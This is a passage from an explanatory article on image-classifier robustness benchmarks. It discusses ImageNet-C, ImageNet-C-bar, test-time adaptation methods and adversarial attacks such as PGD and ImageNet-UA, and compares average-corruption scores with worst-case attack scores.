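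One obvious objection to speckle training is that it may also protect against the three noise types in the test, as the overlaps that Laugros and colleagues measured suggest. It raises accuracy on those types from 27% to 54%, while the other 12 types gain 2.3 points on average. About three quarters of the improvement therefore comes from noise, as with the open breach.

The remaining gain is real, but it is uneven. For the network trained at strength 0.5, these are the changes in accuracy by type, in percentage points:

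| Type | Change | Type | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass blur | +11 | Elastic transformation | +5 |
| Pixelation | +10 | Motion blur | +4 |
| JPEG | +9 | Snow | +2 |
| Defocus blur | +8 | Brightness | 0 |
| Zoom blur | +6 | Contrast | 0 |
| Frost | +6 | Fog | −2 |

The noise-trained network improves most on corruptions that, like noise, damage fine detail, and it doesn't improve on changes to light and contrast. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also cites earlier findings that training with Gaussian noise makes networks worse on contrast and fog. The network therefore seems to have learned to handle some corruptions besides noise, but far from all of them.

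Older experiments had found that training on noise barely helped with other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise in their 2018 study. The Google network in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* also gained little, but its developers trained it from scratch and added noise to every picture. When Rusak and colleagues trained from scratch, they got worse results than when they started from an already trained network. The way noise is used in training evidently matters, so it is too strong to say that noise training doesn't generalise.

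However, they chose their own strength using the test itself. They tried nine values, found that accuracy on ImageNet-C peaked at about 0.5, and carried that network forward as their best. With only nine candidates the effect is probably small, but the four extra types were meant to be used for this kind of selection instead.

Rusak and colleagues' choice of which scores to bracket is also open to dispute. They bracket the score of ANT1×1, a version of their Adversarial Noise Training that draws the noise for each pixel independently, because it overfits to the test's noise types. They don't bracket ANT3×3, whose noise can form small patterns up to three pixels wide, because they consider its noise different enough from the test's. Yet the two versions are almost equally accurate on the test's noise types, at about 65% and 64%, compared with 27% for the ordinary network, so a strict tester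 would bracket both.

The fair main result for a network trained on speckle noise is its average over the 12 corruption types that are not noise. Researchers can also report the average over all types, with a note on the training. Researchers who train on speckle noise also can't use it for tuning, because it would favour whichever network had learned noise best.

### Motion blur without motion blur

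AugMix, by Hendrycks and colleagues, keeps the test corruptions out of training. It makes copies of each training photograph, applies a few simple edits to each copy in a random chain, and blends the results. A single long chain soon ruins a picture, whereas a blend stays closer to the original and still gives great variety. Training also adds a consistency loss, a penalty that grows when the network's label probabilities differ between versions of the same photograph.

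According to Rusak and colleagues, AugMix leaves out the edits that change contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and Cutout, which blanks out part of the picture, so that training and test do not overlap. But they note that one of the remaining edits, posterize, which reduces the number of colour levels, gives a result that looks much like JPEG compression.

Mintun and colleagues tested how much such resemblances matter. They trained a series of networks on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Each network trained with one basic kind of edit, such as a shift or a colour change, and each training picture was an overlay of several randomly edited copies. They then tested all the networks on motion blur, which none had trained on.

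The networks trained with geometric edits did much better than the ordinary network, while those trained with colour edits did no better. The geometric edits helped because they introduced something close to motion blur into the training. The training pictures were made by overlaying several copies of a photograph, each shifted by a different amount, so they looked like photographs taken with a moving camera.

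### Measuring the resemblance

To go beyond one example, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how close a training scheme comes to a corruption. They take a network trained in the ordinary way and use its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its answer. Let $\hat f(x)$ be that list for a picture $x$. An edit or corruption $t$ then has the position

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

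which is the average change it causes over a sample of pictures. Two distortions are close if they push the network's internal description of a picture in the same direction by about the same amount, whatever their code looks like.

A training scheme produces many different edits, so we have to choose which of them to compare with the corruption. Comparing averages is misleading. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero, because the network needed only a few examples to learn the corruption.

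They therefore use the closest edit instead of the average one. The minimal sample distance between a training scheme $p_a$ and a corruption $p_c$ is

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 edits that the scheme produces. The distance is small if even one of them lands near the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues then formed every possible subset of the nine edits used in AugMix, which gives $2^9=512$ training schemes. For each scheme, they compared its distance to a corruption with a trained network's error on that corruption. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if sorting the schemes from closest to farthest also sorts them from lowest to highest error. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. The exceptions were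 pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

Some of the resemblances they and Rusak and colleagues found are easy to miss in a list of names:

| Edit or method in training | Similar test corruption | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaid sideways shifts | Motion blur | Smeared edges |
| Solarize | Impulse noise | Stray bright pixels |
| Posterize | JPEG | Similar appearance |
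| Patch Gaussian (Gaussian noise in a square patch) | The three noise types, frosted glass blur | Random changes to single pixels |

Frosted glass blur belongs with noise here because the benchmark produces it by shuffling neighbouring pixels at random. For the same reason, it may not belong among the "12 other types" above, and noise training helped with it more than with any of the others.

A correlation alone does not show that resemblance causes the low error, since a varied training scheme might be better for other reasons. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 edits from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the test corruptions, and trained networks on selected subsets. Training on about 100 of the closest edits beat the full AugMix mixture by around 1 point of accuracy, while training on the most distant edits lowered accuracy by about 5 points. All of these edits came from the same generator,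 so the difference is hard to explain without resemblance to the test corruptions.

### Ten distortions far from the old ones

If a method's gains come from resemblance, they should shrink on distortions that look different. ImageNet-C-bar is the test of this prediction. Mintun and colleagues chose its ten types as follows:

1. They adapted 30 new distortions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths that left the picture readable for people.
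2. They drew 100,000 candidate sets of ten types at five strengths, and accepted only sets on which an ordinary network had nearly the same average error as on ImageNet-C.
3. For each set, they measured how far every distortion lay from the nearest ImageNet-C corruption.
4. They ranked the 30 types by how much each one added to this distance, repeated the procedure five times, and kept the top ten.

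Without the second step, a search for distance alone would have unfairly picked the hardest pictures, because very strong distortions tend to lie far from everything else. Mintun and colleagues also settled the procedure before they looked at any training method's results on the new types of distortion.

The ten types are blue noise, brown noise, plasma noise, Perlin noise, a single-frequency pattern, concentric sine waves, a checkerboard, sparkles, inverse sparkles, and the rippled light seen through water. The table gives the errors of ResNet-50 networks on both benchmarks, with all distortions applied in memory. The last two columns show the improvement over ordinary training.

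| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT3×3 | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
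| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method does worse on the new types, while the ordinary network does slightly better. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new types AugMix keeps about three fifths of its gain and Patch Gaussian only an eighth. On the CIFAR-10 versions of the two benchmarks, AugMix's error rises from 11.1% to 16.0% and Patch Gaussian's from 17.0% to 23.8%, while the ordinary network's is about 27% on both. Patch Gaussian does worse than ordinary training there on one type, the colour fringes that a poor lens produces, with an error of 59.5% against 42.9%.

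Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new benchmark is simply harder for good networks by testing five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. Three had errors 2 to 3 points lower on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two were at most about 1 point worse. The drop in performance is therefore specific to methods that train on altered pictures.

These results show that leaving a named distortion out of training does not make it unseen, since other augmentations can resemble it. AugMix and DeepAugment still help considerably on distortions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and a network that learned to handle motion blur by training on overlaid shifts is still robust to motion blur. But a good ImageNet-C score does not show that a network is robust to distortions in general.

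The distance is more useful for flagging possible overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions than for proving there is none. It places blue noise far from impulse noise, although the two are similar in concept, and every augmentation method in the table reduces error on blue noise. It also can't explain why Stylized ImageNet does relatively worse, since repainted photographs resemble none of the corruptions. The average error over the ten corruption types also depends on which types are included. Without blue noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 57.4%.

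Mintun and colleagues liken the edits used in training to a training set and the corruptions to a test set, which is tiny because there are only 15 of them. Developers who tune against those corruptions need a separate set of distortions for the final test. They consider the four extra types a poor choice because these look too much like the main 15. A developer who picks the best network on speckle noise, for example, will tend to pick the best one on Gaussian noise.

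The extra types are still useful, because tuning on them is better than tuning on the test itself. But after such tuning, the score on the 15 types is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar distortions. A developer who wants to claim more should also test once on a dissimilar set, such as ImageNet-C-bar, after all choices are final. Yang and colleagues test on both sets and on ImageNet-3DCC. Models trained on billions of pictures from the web raise a similar problem, because nobody has a full list of the distortions in their training data.

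### Networks that change during the test

The networks discussed so far stay fixed after training, but test-time adaptation keeps updating the network as the test pictures arrive. The network gets no labels, but it does get the corrupted pictures, often thousands in a row with the same corruption. The corruption is then no longer unseen, even if the original training included no corrupted pictures. Scores for adapted and fixed networks should therefore be reported separately.

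The simplest method changes only a few numbers stored in batch normalisation layers, which many networks contain. For each internal signal, or channel, such a layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so that later layers receive values in a familiar range. During training, the layer computes both from the current batch of pictures and keeps running averages, which it uses in ordinary operation. Corruption shifts the signals, so the stored averages no longer fit.

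Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean pictures, and fog halves every value. A value of 3, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 1.5. If the layer normalizes it with the stored mean and standard deviation from clean pictures, the result is $(1.5-2)/1=-0.5$, which is below average. If the layer instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the foggy pictures, which are 1 and 0.5, the result is $(1.5-1)/0.5=1$, the same as before the fog.

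*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) applied this repair to ImageNet-C. A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so the method mixes the stored values with those of the test batch:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\sigma_s^2+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\sigma_t^2.$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the stored mean and variance, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are those of the test batch, and $n$ is the number of pictures in the batch. The tester chooses $N$, which sets the weight of the stored values. With $N=0$, the layer uses only the test batch's mean and variance.

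This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 without retraining, and it improved all 25 models tested. For a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, the mCE fell from 53.6 to about 45. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* reported the same effect at about the same time. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer noted that the technique might help less with a ResNeXt network trained on a very large collection of loosely labelled pictures.

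These gains are large enough that results with and without adaptation need to be ranked separately. Adaptation alone lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 14.5 points, about as much as replacing it with the far larger ResNeXt-101. A reader who saw the adapted score of 62.2 in a list of fixed networks would wrongly assume that ResNet-50 is that robust even without many similarly corrupted images to adapt to at once.

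### Adaptation in 2026

Later methods also update some of the network's weights, usually by making its answers more confident or by training it on its own answers. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, survey dozens of them. In the usual test, a network meets all 15 corruptions one after another at severity 5. It doesn't know when the corruption changes, and nobody resets it in between. The survey collects these errors for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

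| Method | What it changes | Error at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 82.0% |
| Re-estimated batch statistics | Stored means and variances | 65.2% |
| TENT | Normalisation settings, for more confident answers | 62.5% |
| CoTTA | The network, guided by a slowly changing copy of itself | 56.2% |
| RMT | As CoTTA, with safeguards against unreliable answers | 54.8% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the error falls from 43.5% without adaptation to 13.9% with RMT. The survey's lowest error there is 12.6%, for a method called Continual-MAE. But that method runs on a vision transformer, while the 43.5% comes from a convolutional network, so the gap between 43.5% and 12.6% reflects both the adaptation and the change of network.

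The gains also depend on conditions that robustness scores don't usually involve. Maharana and colleagues note that the standard test feeds the network large, well-mixed batches in a fixed order of corruptions. When TENT runs through the CIFAR-10-C sequence ten times without a reset, its errors build up until it mislabels more than half the pictures, which is worse than not adapting. Methods built around batch normalisation also fail on networks that don't have it. In a test on labelling street scenes in bad weather, both TENT and re-estimated statistics did worse than the unadapted transformer.

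Batch size can decide whether adaptation helps. Dip and Etemad (2026), in *SPeaR*, keep the whole network frozen and insert a small module that multiplies each channel by one number and adds another. The module starts out changing nothing. It then learns from the test pictures, under a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, and skips batches on which the network is already confident. Dip and Etemad compared it with other methods at three batch sizes, resetting between corruptions. These are some of the errors at severity 5:

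| Method | CIFAR-10-C, batch of 4 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 256 | ImageNet-C, batch of 4 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.1% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| TENT | 58.3% | 24.3% | 19.5% | 78.5% | 63.5% | 61.2% |
| DeYO | 86.3% | 35.2% | 19.3% | 81.4% | 65.1% | 60.6% |
| ROID | 32.1% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 77.9% | 59.8% | 56.2% |
| SPeaR | 24.7% | 19.2% | 16.9% | 65.9% | 60.9% | 54.8% |

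Every method more than halves the error on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 256 images, but DeYO doubles it with batches of four. SPeaR performs best with small batches, though ROID beats it on ImageNet-C with batches of 16. The older methods may be at some disadvantage because Dip and Etemad ran them with their published settings, without retuning them for small batches.

Results for the same method also vary between papers. When Dip and Etemad ran CoTTA through the ImageNet-C sequence, its error was 64.9%, compared with 56.2% in the survey. That gap is larger than the gaps between most methods in the survey's table. A comparison is only safe when one team has run all the methods with the same network, files and image order.

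### Putting fixed and adapted results side by side

The row without adaptation is the most important one in any such table. It shows what the network can do with a single unexpected picture, and the difference between it and the adapted row is the contribution of the method. Both rows need the same trained network. Dip and Etemad's results on CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, can be laid out like this:

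| | Fixed network | Same network, adapting with SPeaR |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the 15 corruptions, level 5 | 46.5% | 32.4% |
| Error on clean pictures | 22.7% | 23.9% on average during the run |
| Original training | With AugMix | With AugMix |
| Corrupted pictures available before the answer | None | Unlabelled test pictures, all 15 types in sequence, no reset |

The line on original training matters because AugMix has already made the fixed network more robust than an ordinary one. The clean error shows how much worse the network does on undistorted images after adapting, which is about a point here and possibly much more for a method that drifts. The entry should also give the batch size, the number of updates per batch, and whether the method needs any of the original training data.

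Results measured only at level 5 should be labeled as such. The unadapted ResNet-50's error is about 81% at that level but averages 60.8% over all five levels, so an adapted network with 55% error at level 5 has improved far more than a comparison with the usual average suggests.

Tuning is as much of a risk in adaptation as in training. Adaptation methods have learning rates and thresholds, and setting them by trying values on the 15 test types uses the test's labels, even though the method itself never does. The four extra types can be used to choose these settings too.

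Which column matters depends on how the network will be used. A camera on a foggy motorway produces thousands of similar pictures in a row, so the adapted score at a realistic batch size is a reasonable guide to performance. A website that labels one uploaded photograph at a time, each with a different fault, gives the network no such run of pictures to adapt to, so the fixed network's score is the better guide.

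## How an average over many distortions differs from a test against one attack

In an invented example, a tester runs two models on the same eleven distortions. Model A mislabels 20% of the images under each of ten distortions and 90% under the eleventh, fog. Model B mislabels 30% under every distortion.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 26.4% | 30% |
| Error on the worst type | 90% | 30% |
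| Images that fail under at least one distortion | 90% to 100% | 30% to 100% |

Model A does better on the mean, and model B does better on the worst type. The third row depends on whether the same images fail each time, so the error rates alone can't determine it. If model B mislabels the same 30% of images under every distortion, it labels the other 70% correctly under all eleven. If each model's failures are independent, model B mislabels $1-0.7^{11}$, or 98.0%, of the images at least once, which is hardly better than model A's 98.9%. Model B could also do worse than model A, if it mislabels every image under some distortion while all of model A's failures fall within the 90% that it mislabels in fog. To compute this score, a tester has to keep the results for every image.

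The mean suits a system when distortions occur by chance and about equally often. If fog affects a share $w$ of the pictures, model A's expected error is $20\%+70\%\times w$, so A is the better choice until fog affects one picture in seven. The worst type matters more when one condition can last, as with a roadside camera in a place where fog lasts whole mornings. The share of images that fail at least once suits a system that people try to fool, because someone trying to get a forbidden photograph past a filter can try all eleven edits and needs only one to work.

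An adversarial attack also needs only one success per image, but it searches among all the changes within a size limit instead of trying a short list.

### How a gradient-based attack works

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. It relies on the gradient, a list with one number per pixel value. Each number indicates how fast the loss would grow if that pixel value rose slightly. In outline, the attack does the following:

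1. Set a budget, for example that no pixel value may change by more than 4 on the scale from 0 to 255.
2. Start from the photograph or from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient and move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, often 50 to 200 times, and check the model's label.

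If the model mislabels the attacked image, it fails on that image within the budget, but a correct label may only mean that the search missed a harmful change. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's true accuracy within the budget, and a better search can lower that bound. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* points out that computing the true value exactly requires solving an NP-hard problem for every image.

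The bound can be very loose. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2 and a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, meaning that it learned from pictures altered by an attack. They used PGD first and then two stronger searches from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. These are the accuracies on ImageNet:

| Largest change per pixel value | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, stronger search | DINOv2, PGD | DINOv2, stronger search |
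|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.8% | 43.6% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 38.9% | 33.8% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 23.9% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

Quadrupling the PGD attack's budget lowered DINOv2's accuracy by only 2 points, while the ResNet-50 lost half its accuracy. Because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows and many more, such a small drop for DINOv2 suggests that the attack's search stalled.

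Trying distortions at random is a far weaker search than using gradients to find them. In another comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, average accuracy was 74.1% under a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% under a gradient-based search. A model that withstands a thousand random settings of a distortion may still fail at a setting chosen to fool it.

A corruption test doesn't search for distortions that fool the model, so two testers with the same model and the same files should get the same score. The uncertainty is whether the chosen distortions represent those the model will encounter in use.

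### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Both tests concern the set of images that the model gets wrong. A corruption test measures how often random distortions produce an image in this set, and an attack measures how close the nearest image in the set is to a clean photograph. For Gaussian noise, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* uses geometry to relate the two measurements.

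A picture with $n$ pixel values is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves it a distance of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. In a linear model, a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies lands on the wrong side, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $\mu$ of the curve below it. For $\mu=1\%$, this point is −2.33.

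CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 pixel values. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, random noise with $\sigma=0.1$ moves a picture by about 5.54. If the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean picture, about 24 times closer. Random noise spreads its movement over thousands of directions, so very little of it points towards that error, while an attack can move straight towards it. A model that is right on 99% of noisy copies can therefore still have an error so close to the clean picture that people would not notice the change.

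Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so the researchers checked how well the formula fits them. For each test picture, they estimated the noise level at which the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the linear prediction. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training increased the tolerated noise more, while adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

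The prediction can be far off for single pictures. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for one particular wrong label found an error at 0.189, but a search that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a firmer result without assuming anything about the model. If the model misclassifies a share $\mu < 1/2$ of the noisy copies of a picture, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. In the CIFAR-10 example, this distance is 0.23. However, the theorem applies to attacks on noisy pictures, not clean ones.

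Frequent errors in noise guarantee that an attack on noisy pictures will succeed, but rare errors do not guarantee that it will fail. This is because a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as a given error rate allows, and any other shape can bring them closer. The paper concludes that models must become perfectly robust to average corruptions before they can be robust in the worst case, but this goes further than the theorem, which applies only to Gaussian noise.

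One of the paper's results also limits the connection. Adversarial training had made a network for handwritten digits much more resistant to small changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random pixels turned black, its accuracy was 27.5%, against 81.4% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to treat every pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes but fails when noise pushes a pixel across the threshold.

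The researchers also tested several published defences for ImageNet models, including JPEG compression of the input and random resizing. Newer attacks had already broken all of them, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. These defences had only made the gradient useless to an attacker's search. A noise test is therefore a simple check on a claimed defence. Failing it is grounds for suspicion but not proof that the defence doesn't work, because the digit network would also fail even though it resists small changes.

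### What adversarial training does to common corruptions

The same paper compares training methods on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severity levels for an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1:

| Type | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
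| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Frosted glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | 77.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
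| Elastic transformation | 84.8% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| JPEG | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Average | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raises average accuracy by almost 5 points, but it helps on only eight of the 15 corruption types and lowers accuracy on the other seven. Noise training helps on seven and lowers accuracy on eight. Both methods help most against corruptions that damage fine detail and hurt most on fog and contrast. With noise of up to 0.4 in training, accuracy on contrast falls to 41.5%, and the average falls to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's average.

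The two training methods give nearly the same mean error, but their errors on the worst distortion type differ. The noise-trained network's worst error is 41.1%, on contrast, while the adversarially trained network's is 31.2%, on impulse noise. The ordinary network's worst error is higher than both, at 48.9% on frosted glass blur. Adversarial training has made the errors more even across types. The adversarially trained network still does badly on some severe distortions, such as fog at level 5, where its accuracy is 44% and the ordinary network's is 77%.

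A good corruption score can also go with almost no resistance to attack. Calian and colleagues measured both for the same CIFAR-10 networks. Their attack limits the $L_2$ size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes:

| Training | Mean error on CIFAR-10-C | Accuracy under attack, size 0.5 | Accuracy under attack, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
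| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA | 7.8% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial training ($L_2$) | 17.4% | 67.1% | 30.7% |

A model trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment makes fewer than half as many errors on corrupted pictures as an adversarially trained model, but the smaller attack succeeds against it on 97% of the pictures. AdA, Calian and colleagues' own method, runs training pictures through an image-processing network and searches for changes to that network's weights that make its output hard to classify. Adding AdA to the combination improves both scores, so robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks do not always conflict, but the score under attack is still far below that of adversarial training.

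The gains from adversarial training are again uneven. The adversarially trained network has an error of 13.9% on noisy pictures, compared with 43.0% for the ordinary network, but on weather effects the two are almost equal, at 19.3% and 19.8%.

Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar raw scores, or logits, to a photograph and an attacked copy of it. Other researchers soon found attacks that defeated this defence, but it still helped with common distortions. On a small-picture version of ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with this method changed its label 41% less often from frame to frame, and that shifts among its five most probable labels fell by 40%. These measures reflect stability, not accuracy, but steadier labels are useful for video, and attack results alone would not have shown the improvement.

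### ImageNet-UA and attacks held out of training

ImageNet-UA applies the rule of unseen distortions to attacks. The defender may train against some attacks, and the tester then uses different ones. Its first version, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, holds out six:

| Attack | What the search adjusts |
|---|---|
| $L_1$ | Pixel values, with a limit on the sum of all changes |
| Elastic | The direction and distance in which small regions shift |
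| JPEG | The numbers that encode the picture in compressed form |
| Fog | The random amounts in the diamond-square algorithm |
| Snow | The intensity and direction of the flakes |
| Gabor | The shape of striped noise patterns laid over the picture |

ImageNet-C generates its fog with the same algorithm, but it sets the algorithm's values at random, while the attack chooses them to mislead the particular model. This choice can matter more than the strength of the distortion. In the snow attack, the search often makes the flakes fainter than in random snowfall, yet they reduce the model's accuracy more.

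A model that looks robust to small distortions can fail on larger ones, so the tester applies every attack at six sizes. Kang and colleagues set the range of sizes for each attack using models trained against that attack. The range starts at the largest size at which such a model is almost as accurate as on clean pictures. It ends where the model's accuracy drops below 25% or people can no longer recognise the object.

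The score for one attack is the Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR):

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ under attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon_k$. The Adversarial Training Accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)$, is the best accuracy that a model trained against $A$ reaches at the same size. The division has the same purpose as dividing by AlexNet's errors in the mCE, but the reference is a strong defence instead of a weak network. According to OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the method, a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence built with knowledge of the attack.

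The $L_\infty$ attack, for example, limits the largest change to any pixel value. At its six sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the reference accuracies are 84.6%, 82.1%, 76.2%, 66.9%, 40.1% and 12.9%, which average 60.5%. A UAR of 72.1 therefore corresponds to an average accuracy of about 43.6%.

The mean over the six held-out attacks is the mUAR:

$$\mathrm{mUAR}=\tfrac{1}{6}\big[\mathrm{UAR}(L_1)+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big].$$

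Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against $L_\infty$ attacks of increasing size:

| Training size | Clean accuracy | UAR against $L_\infty$ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

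Up to size 4, resistance to both the training attack and the held-out attacks rises. From size 4 to size 32, the UAR against $L_\infty$ rises from 72.1 to 88.1, while the mUAR falls from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only against the training attack would mistake the size-32 network for a clear improvement.

Fitting the $L_\infty$ attack too closely explains the lower mUAR better than the fall in clean accuracy over this range does. A network trained against $L_2$ attacks has a still lower clean accuracy, 68.3%, but an mUAR of 50.5. Even the size-32 network has more than twice the mUAR of an ordinary one, so $L_\infty$ training does harm only when there is too much of it.

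Training against more attacks hardly helped. Joint training against $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ took twice as much compute as $L_2$ training alone but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

Because the mUAR is a mean, it can hide a failure against a single attack. AugMix, which uses no attacks in training, raises a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. It roughly doubles the scores against snow and fog, but the score against the JPEG attack stays at 1.8. An attacker who can choose the distortion would use JPEG, so a claim about security needs to include the lowest UAR as well as the mean.

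### The version with eighteen new attacks

The reworked benchmark, which also appears under the title *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Kaufmann and colleagues define the quantity it estimates as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\left[\min_{x'\in S_x^A}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\right].$$

The set $S_x^A$ contains every version of picture $x$ that attack $A$ may produce. The term in the brackets is 1 if the model labels all of them correctly and 0 if it mislabels any. The formula therefore takes the worst case within each attack and averages over attacks. The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight core attacks at a medium size, and it is not divided by a reference defence.

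In a study with human raters, the majority label was correct for 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones, so the attacks leave most objects recognisable.

Kaufmann and colleagues also ran the same attacks without the search, with random settings, and compared both results with ImageNet-C. For UA2, higher is better, and for mCE, lower is better:

| ResNet-50 trained with | mCE | UA2, random settings | UA2, optimised settings |
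|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs only | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training ($L_2$) | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |
| Adversarial training ($L_\infty$) | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |

With random settings, the ranking is close to ImageNet-C's. The two adversarially trained networks come last in that ranking but first when the settings are optimised. Both columns use the same types of distortion, so the difference comes from the search for optimised settings. This is the clearest evidence that average and worst-case tests measure different things, though it rests on only six networks.

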